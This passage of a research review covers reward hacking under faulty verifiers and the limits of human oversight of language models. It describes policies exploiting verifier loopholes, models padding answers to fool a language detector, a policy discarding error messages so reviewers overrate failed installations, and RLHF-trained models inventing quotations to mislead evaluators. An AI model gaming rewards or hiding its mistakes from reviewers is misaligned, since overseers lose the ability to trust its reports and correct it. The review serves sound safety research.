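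This also shows that the three-class illustration is too simple, because training can only make methods more common, not correct outputs as such. At the start, an honest attempt at the sum succeeded about one time in five, while writing fake Python succeeded every time. Training with a verifier that accepts all correct answers can therefore still favour a bad method over a good one that the policy has not yet mastered.

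Results with a weaker trigger support this reading. When the "python" rule fired only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and the Qwen run began to fall but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the rule and learning was close to normal, probably because fake code then earned about half a point on average and honest arithmetic overtook it before it became common.

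### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

To predict which triggers do the most damage, Egashira and colleagues introduced a quantity called conditional advantage. They take the outputs that contain a trigger $t$, compute each one's advantage $A^*$ using the true verdicts instead of the verifier's, and average:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, such as a particular phrase. Suppose one of four answers to a question is correct, with a true advantage of +1.73, and each wrong answer has a true advantage of −0.58. If the phrase appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage on that question is the average of those two answers' advantages, +0.58. A positive value means that the phrase tends to appear in good answers.

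They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's outputs. These are four runs they describe in detail:

| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
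| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the prompt's instructions, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Phrases that accompanied good work tended to produce plateaus, whether they were frequent or rare, because the model picked them up while learning to do the sums. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly did no harm. Egashira and colleagues argue that the true reward does not reinforce these phrases, so learning the task makes them even rarer.

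The policy thus picked up a trigger more easily when it accompanied good work, and the trigger did less damage. A trigger that accompanied bad work had to be fairly common from the start to spread, but it could then destroy the policy's ability to do the task. The phrases' frequencies all fell within a narrow range, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger that appears in one output in a thousand would also fade or just take longer to spread.

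### Why a smaller error can do more harm

The most direct evidence against judging a verifier by its error rate comes from a change to the rule for near misses. The original rule accepted wrong answers within a set distance on either side of the right one. Egashira and colleagues halved this range, so that the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high but not slightly too low, or the reverse. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a lower false positive rate at the start, but training with it ended with worse results than training with the original, especially for OLMo.

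They suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate. With a two-sided range, the correct answer is in the middle, so aiming for it is still a good way to get approval. If the range is one-sided, the correct answer is at the edge, where a small error in one direction gets rejected, so an answer slightly off in the other direction is safer than the correct one.

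Symmetric ranges don't reliably prevent collapse, however. An instruction-tuned Qwen model collapsed under two-sided ranges too, at every width Egashira and colleagues tried except the narrowest, which allowed an error of one part in ten thousand. They think this happened because the model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses did little to improve it.

### Why systematic false negatives mostly cause delay

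Systematic false negatives had much milder effects. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a particular formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then learned normally. A false negative penalises the outputs that the verifier misjudges, so the policy produces fewer of them and the error rate falls, whereas a false positive rewards such outputs and makes them more common.

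Accuracy recovered even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at the start meant almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and then its arithmetic improved. OLMo got around the rule by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The resulting models would therefore answer English questions in Chinese or pad their answers with repetitive words. The true reward measured only arithmetic, so it did not penalize either behavior.

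The policy also needs an alternative that the verifier accepts. If a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, all the rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing about that subject. A false negative can also interact with a false positive. When Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with the "Certainly" trigger, Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it away from the English trigger word but only delayed its learning to use it. OLMo collapsed completely in the same setting.

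### A policy has to come across the mistake

The models already wrote most of these triggers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested one that the model rarely wrote, using an AI judge that accepted any answer that left out the usual box around the final result. A policy seeded with such answers began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. An unseeded policy gave only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never began to exploit the judge.

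*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates how soon a policy discovers a planted bias in a judge from how fast it exploits the bias afterwards. Policies took longer to discover biases whose triggers had less to do with performing the task well, which resembles the effect of conditional advantage. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. In one setting, a larger planted bonus sped up discovery but did not make the shortcut easier to write, and the shortcut took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of outputs whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

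### A real test suite with false positives

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring false positives. MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project wrote about 105 more tests for each problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the problems, using either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward, with five random seeds for each reward. Zhang registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

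The original, leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 problems outside the training set, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points worse to 0.42 points better for the version trained on the leaky tests. This is good evidence against a large loss but weaker evidence against a proportionate one, because training added less than three points, which left little improvement to lose.

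The share of false positives among rewarded programs also stayed about the same, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps, twice as long, and again found no increase. This result is convincing for the DeepSeek model, where the measurement was precise, but the test on the Llama model probably could not have detected a rise of four percentage points.

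Training put some pressure on the models to write wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs. In Zhang's explanation, training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests. The untrained models produced the same wrong results, which in most cases made up at least as large a share of false positives before training as after.

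A further reason may be that each MBPP leak was specific to a single problem, so the policy had no general habit to learn. In the largest persistent group of false positives, Zhang found 55 confirmed wrong programs, and no two were the same. Writing "python", by contrast, earned a reward on every question, so a policy that had picked up the habit could use it everywhere. The "/safedir" fault falls in between, because it would earn approval in many tasks that check file paths but in no others.

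Zhang could also predict which problems would produce the most false positives during training. The audit sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On problems that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Half of all the false positives came from 18 problems. The audit did not predict whether the model's performance would be harmed. The Qwen model improved 1.6 points less on held-out problems with leaky tests, while the DeepSeek model showed a difference in the opposite direction.

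Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 48% were incorrect solutions. Many of the others failed the stricter tests because the additional tests were faulty, used invalid inputs or required a different convention. Part of the 8.37 points therefore reflects errors in the stricter tests.

### How well the pattern generalises

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion from their 58 studies is that how often a verifier makes an error matters less than whether a policy can find the error and learn to repeat it. When policies could exploit a false positive, their accuracy stalled or collapsed, sometimes even when the verifier had rarely erred at first. Systematic errors that the policy could not trigger either had a limited effect or gradually reduced accuracy. In one study they describe, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones.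 Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

The claim risks being circular, because the easiest way to tell that an error was exploitable is to see that a policy exploited it. Gupta and Joshi classify the MBPP leaks as errors that a policy cannot exploit. Yet Zhang's models often produced the wrong programs and earned rewards for them, which seems to meet Gupta and Joshi's definition of exploitable. The claim is useful to developers only if they can estimate exploitability before training. Conditional advantage and starting frequency can help with this, but computing them requires true verdicts and a guess at the trigger.

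The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for long, multi-step agent tasks, so the only evidence about those verifiers comes from audits.

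## How often do human reviewers miss errors in AI output, and does AI assistance help?

In several recent experiments, people reviewing AI output missed more than half of its errors, often while feeling sure of their verdicts. AI assistance tends to help reviewers when the assistant is right, but when it is wrong, some forms of assistance leave them catching fewer errors than they would alone. Most of these studies did not train a model on the reviewers' verdicts, so the miss rates may not hold once a policy adapts to the reviewer.

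### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the researchers had planted a silent defect, meaning that the agent's code passed the automated checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In two others the code was correct, and in the remaining two it visibly failed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on inputs of their own and question the agent. There were 71 silent defects with a usable result:

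| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant produced no evidence that could expose the defect, and left it in | 34 |
| The participant produced such evidence but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked something beyond the compulsory tests, but the checks were often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example, or even testing more carefully with a cancelled charge, would not necessarily expose this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Participants more or less had to suspect where the defect was to find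 it by testing.

A reviewer whose verdicts train a model only has to reject bad code, not repair it. Participants did slightly better by that standard, noticing 32 of the 71 defects (45%). Both figures depend on which defects the researchers planted, so neither is a general rate for human reviewers. The share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It also rose with skill, from 17% among self-described beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

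Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions they left defective, and on average they were nearly as confident in these as in the ones they had fixed. A developer who kept only the confident verdicts for training would keep most of the mistakes. This confidence is understandable, since passing a few tests is evidence that the code works, even when those tests have no bearing on the defect. Time spent was a better indicator, with participants averaging 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they left unfixed, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

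After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but were better at recognising a defect. Seeing an obvious failure also seemed to make them more attentive for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, successful training would make reviewers less attentive, because they would see fewer obvious mistakes.

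### Research that adds confidence without finding the error

The coding tasks were short, so participants may have needed more time and better sources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people both. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

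GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were right 74% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer unread. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. When the answer was wrong, experts thought at least one of the questions would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction. The group with the lists scored 73%, no better than the group without them.

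Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The freelancers read the model's argument before they searched, so they could easily have looked for support for it. However, the randomised comparison did not vary whether people saw the answer first, so it does not establish confirmation bias as the cause.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people each talked to GPT-3.5 about four two-choice questions, one of which it had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. On that question, 72 people (38%) chose the right answer, fewer than the half expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues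 doubt that this method will keep working, because it depends on the model being inconsistent, and a more capable model may stay consistent even when it is wrong.

They also reanalysed an older study in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises scores as long as people know things the model does not, but it doesn't require them to evaluate the model's answers, and it helps less as models learn more.

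### A wrong grade with an AI label

People might defer like this to any source that seems competent, human or not. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this by changing only the stated source of a grade. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade a student's exercise that already had a grade of 5 out of 10, and told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient.

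When the grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as an AI's. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues think teachers took harshness in an AI as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is only suggestive because they asked about perceived competence after the grading.

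The lenient grade is more relevant to a feedback loop, because accepting it is like accepting a wrong output. The experiment found no harm from the AI label in that case, but the estimate is imprecise and compatible with an effect of up to 0.4 points. The larger concern may be that teachers ended up almost two points from the fair grade under either label, even though the original error was only three points and they had the answer key. Some may simply be generous graders, but reviewers who start from someone else's verdict seem to correct only part of the error, whoever made it.

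### How an average can hide lost corrections

AI assistance is supposed to make up for these weaknesses. OpenAI's CriticGPT, the 2024 critic that reported the "/safedir" fault, is the best-known early attempt. McAleese and colleagues found that on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Its main problem was reporting bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people in these teams contributed mostly by removing false alarms.

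More recent results are less encouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by an AI and deciding whether a robot's plan is unsafe. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people. They also tested two kinds of assistance. In one, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks and filled in those it was confident about.

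Overall accuracy was 62.5% without assistance and 61.7% with the candidate answers, which looks like no effect. But on the questions that Sonnet itself got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without assistance and only 20.6% with it. For every 1,000 questions, the figures work out like this:

| | Questions | People right, unassisted | People right, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
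| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers on questions Sonnet had already answered correctly and lost 56 on questions it had answered wrong. The losses matter more to a developer, who could have gotten the 48 answers from Sonnet but had no one else to correct its errors.

Assistance could weaken a training signal much more than it lowers reviewers' accuracy. Suppose a developer rewarded Sonnet whenever its answer matched the human one, and every question had two possible answers. Unassisted reviewers would accept 76% of Sonnet's correct answers and 63% of its wrong ones, for a Youden's J of 0.13. Assisted reviewers would accept 84% and 79%, for a J of 0.04. Overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, while J would fall by more than two thirds. Many of the real questions had more than two possible answers, so reviewers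 could be wrong without agreeing with Sonnet, and the true values of J would be higher.

With the subtasks, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method was supposed to direct human effort to the parts where the model had low confidence. But on one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people spent most of their time reviewing its answers.

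The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. On unsafe detailed plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the subtasks, while it rose on safe plans. Assisted reviewers were more lenient, which would mean more false positives in training.

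Shi and colleagues may not have assigned people to groups at random, so the differences between groups could partly reflect who took part. The assistants also had no web search on two sets of questions where the benchmarked models could use it. Small decisions about the data also matter a good deal in this kind of study. The researchers at first included older, unassisted responses for some questions, which gave the unassisted group more votes per question. Those extra votes alone made assistance look harmful until the researchers removed them.

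### Showing evidence or showing an answer

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI assistant's output cause problems for reviewers. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups of about 72 people each. They focused on 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about. It was right on only 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict of unassisted people in an earlier round was right on 71.3%.

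People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker judged correctly. On sentences it judged wrongly, they scored 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% for people without help. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the fact-checker was right but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Of the nine kinds of assistance, only showing the evidence by itself significantly raised overall accuracy.

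Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, with explanations, on questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. About two thirds of the gain came from the 38% of questions that the model had right, and the improvement on the rest was not statistically significant. Here are the changes in accuracy across the three studies, in percentage points:

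| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 | significant fall |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Partly completed subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

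The two experiments with candidate answers gave different results on whether people lose accuracy when the AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues used questions that people found very hard, so participants may have had few correct answers to lose. In both studies, offering alternatives did little to help people avoid a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues' participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by shuffling the candidates and hiding the model's confidence. But on a lie-detection test, when the candidate the model rated most likely was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have been more accurate, so the wrong answers probably came with more convincing rationales, or appealed to people for the same reasons that the model rated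 them highly.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out what the reviewer is supposed to judge. Xu and colleagues found that splitting raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but that people got none of the deception questions right. In one kind of failure, the model divided a conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

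### Court files with quotations attached

An experiment with court files had better results, even though reviewers saw the AI's recommendation. When a person does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages its recommendation is based on. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the file, and the reviewer can open the page it came from. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant.

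Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They were also better at telling good filings from bad ones. For defects serious enough to block a judgment, J was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.73 with it, and for errors in the amount claimed it was 0.54 without and 0.85 with. These values are based on only 11 and 18 defective filings. The software also marked any requirement that a student had not reached after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have disadvantaged the slower, unassisted group.

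Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though on several requirements they accepted a few that unassisted students would have avoided. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements, so even copying its answers would have made students more accurate. On six of the seven, assisted students scored slightly higher than the assistant alone, as one would expect if they were checking its work, but the differences are too small to be sure.

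### Review time and workload

Court staff work under much tighter limits than the students did. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles spend four minutes on a case. The average file is about 55 pages long, and research assistants who audited the files took 14 minutes each. In a sample of 92 requests, the assistants found six with defects that should have blocked the judgment, and the court had granted all six. Unassisted law students, with ten minutes and an explicit checklist, rejected 73% of such filings. The filings came from debt buyers rather than from an AI, but the gap suggests that well-run experiments can greatly overstate how many errors reviewers catch in routine work.

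Reviewers under pressure may also skip the review. At one firm, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. If reviewers notice 45% of silent defects when they look, as in the coding experiment, this drop would reduce the share of all such defects they notice from 40% to 31%, even if no individual reviewer got worse. The loss would be smaller if the unreviewed changes were mainly low-risk. If a developer treats merged code as approved code, a merged change that nobody read counts as much as a carefully reviewed one.

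However, spending more time does not always improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that people often took much longer with assistance without getting better answers, and the freelancers who researched each question for 20 minutes only matched the accuracy of a strategy that takes no time.

### What separates help from over-reliance

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the reviewer could settle the question with what the assistant provided. If the assistant quotes the court file, a reviewer can check the date of a debtor's last payment in seconds. A plausible rationale is another argument to assess, which may require knowledge the reviewer lacks. The lists of research questions that Recchia and colleagues tested fall in between. They showed people where to look but left them to find and interpret the evidence, and they did not help.

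The assistant's reliability on the cases being reviewed also matters. The court assistant was right on 87% to 98% of decisions, depending on the requirement, so students who trusted it were seldom misled. Jain and colleagues tested verdicts on sentences where the fact-checker was less accurate than the people it advised. Nobody has tested the court assistant without its quotations, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from the quotations and how much from its accuracy. In a feedback loop, the assistant has to be right specifically about the errors that the policy makes and the reviewer misses, which is doubtful if the assistant is a copy of the policy or a closely related model.

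Developers can also try to limit over-reliance by asking people only about cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority verdict of people who had seen the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Shi and colleagues found that the approach did not carry over to the broader set of tasks. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Any such rule also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unreviewed.

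Warnings have a modest effect at best. Jain and colleagues warned their participants in several places that the fact-checker could be misleading, but those who saw its reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with advice from a biased AI. Among those who knew in advance that it could make errors, 93% later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice tended to rate it as more helpful, so asking reviewers whether they like an assistant is a poor way to evaluate it.

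The right kind of assistance can also change as reviewers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer gave a significant benefit on the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. Showing the fact-checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate on these sentences than having no help.

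## Does training on human approval make errors harder to see?

Training on human approval can make errors harder to see, because a policy can gain approval by disguising its mistakes as well as by making fewer of them. A mathematical model shows that this incentive can arise when reviewers see only part of what happened. In experiments, people have approved more wrong outputs after such training than before it. But the best-known experiment used unusual training conditions, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is unclear.

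### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a policy that does some of its work out of the reviewer's sight. For example, the policy might install software while the reviewer reads only the log. Different sequences of events can produce the same log, so the reviewer has to guess what happened. In the paper's model, the reviewer rates a log by averaging the true reward of each sequence that could have produced it, weighted by how likely that sequence seems. Training on these ratings increases the reviewer's estimate of the reward, which may differ from the true reward.

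Let $G(s)$ be the true reward of a course of events $s$, and let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the reviewer's estimate after reading the log. The reviewer's overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

Averaging over everything a policy $\pi$ does gives its true reward $R(\pi)$, its apparent reward $R_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ and the reviewer's average errors. These are related by

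$$R_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = R(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing one policy with another. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the reviewer overestimates it more than the other policy and its apparent reward is higher. It shows overjustification if the reviewer underestimates it less but its true reward is lower. For instance, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

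Ties aside, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not actually the best. Such a policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the truly best policy, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger, which means that overestimation is higher, underestimation is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same course of events always produces the same log. A policy can learn to hide mistakes without any intention to deceive if hiding them earns a better rating than reporting them.

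### A hidden error message

In the paper's main example, a policy has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can install CUDA with normal logging, or add a short instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log either way. If the installation fails and the policy has discarded the errors, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the policy had stopped there.

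| What happened after the drivers were installed | True reward | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installation succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| Policy stopped without trying CUDA | 1 | $1 - p(5+r)$ |
| CUDA installation failed, with an error message | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installation failed, with no error message | $-4-r$ | $1 - p(5+r)$ |

Here $p$ is the reviewer's suspicion, meaning the probability they assign to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. The penalty $r$ is how much worse they consider a hidden failure than a reported one. Their estimate for such a log is $(1-p)\times 1 + p(-4-r)$, which simplifies to $1 - p(5+r)$. Hiding the failure gets a better rating than reporting it if

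$$1 - p(5+r) > -4, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, hiding a failure benefits the model unless the reviewer is more than 83% sure that a failure has been hidden. If the reviewer doesn't object to hiding itself ($r = 0$), hiding helps unless the reviewer is certain, because the reviewer would at worst see an ordinary failure, and any doubt makes the result look better than that.

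Suppose $r = 1$, the installation succeeds half the time, and the reviewer's suspicion is 50%. With normal logging, the true reward averages 3.5 and the reviewer estimates it correctly. Discarding error messages lowers the true reward to 3.0 but raises the estimate to 4.5, so training on the ratings favours hiding errors. When Lang and colleagues simulated this kind of training, the policy switched between hiding and reporting errors exactly where the formula predicts.

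Making reviewers more suspicious doesn't always help. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the policy should stop after installing the drivers, for a reward of 1. A reviewer who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure would rate this at −4.4. Attempting the installation with normal logging is worth only −2.5 on average, but it gets a better rating because the reviewer can see that nothing is hidden. To avoid suspicion, the trained policy therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, which is called overjustification.

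A reviewer who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would estimate its reward correctly on average. The failures therefore depend on the reviewer having mistaken beliefs about the policy. Training can easily make a reviewer's beliefs wrong. For example, a reviewer may correctly believe that an untrained policy rarely hides errors, and still believe it after training has made hiding common.

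Lang and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback may not contain enough information to correct for what the reviewer cannot see. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log with or without the instruction to discard errors, so developers cannot tell from the ratings how the reviewer would value each case. The researchers also tested a corrected method in four small simulations where standard training chose the wrong action. It found the right action in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck.

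The theory assumes that reviewers weigh every possible course of events, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. It also describes the policy that would be best under unlimited feedback, which a real training run might never reach.

Fabricated citations create a similar problem in ordinary text. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that human preferences are usually collected without this time-consuming step.

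### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at spotting a model's errors. In the reading task, a policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a policy wrote a Python program for an algorithmic problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average). The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train both policies, each of which had about seven billion parameters.

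The people who judged the results did not supply the training reward. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two reward models. They trained one on 8,525 examples from an earlier study in which people evaluated answers and arguments, and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' responses.

The researchers did not have enough human evaluations to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

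For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs produced before and after training, without knowing which was which, and no one judged the same question twice. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

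| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

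Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task's own reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, so the share of wrong verdicts is roughly $(1-J)/2$, where $J$ is Youden's J. By this formula, $J$ fell from about 0.18 to about 0.04, which means that after training the evaluators could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

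Training can raise the false positive rate by removing the obvious errors, but Wen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two choices, so the policy picked the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. The comparison used roughly 100 questions per task.

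The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the trained policy's outputs, as did 71% of the readers under one reward model and 76% under the other. With so few programmers, the programming result only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.049$).

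### What the policies learned to do

On the reading questions, the untrained policy also made up evidence for wrong answers, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Training made the made-up evidence more convincing. When asked about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained policy was also better at picking misleading fragments from the passage, and its arguments were more consistent. The untrained policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

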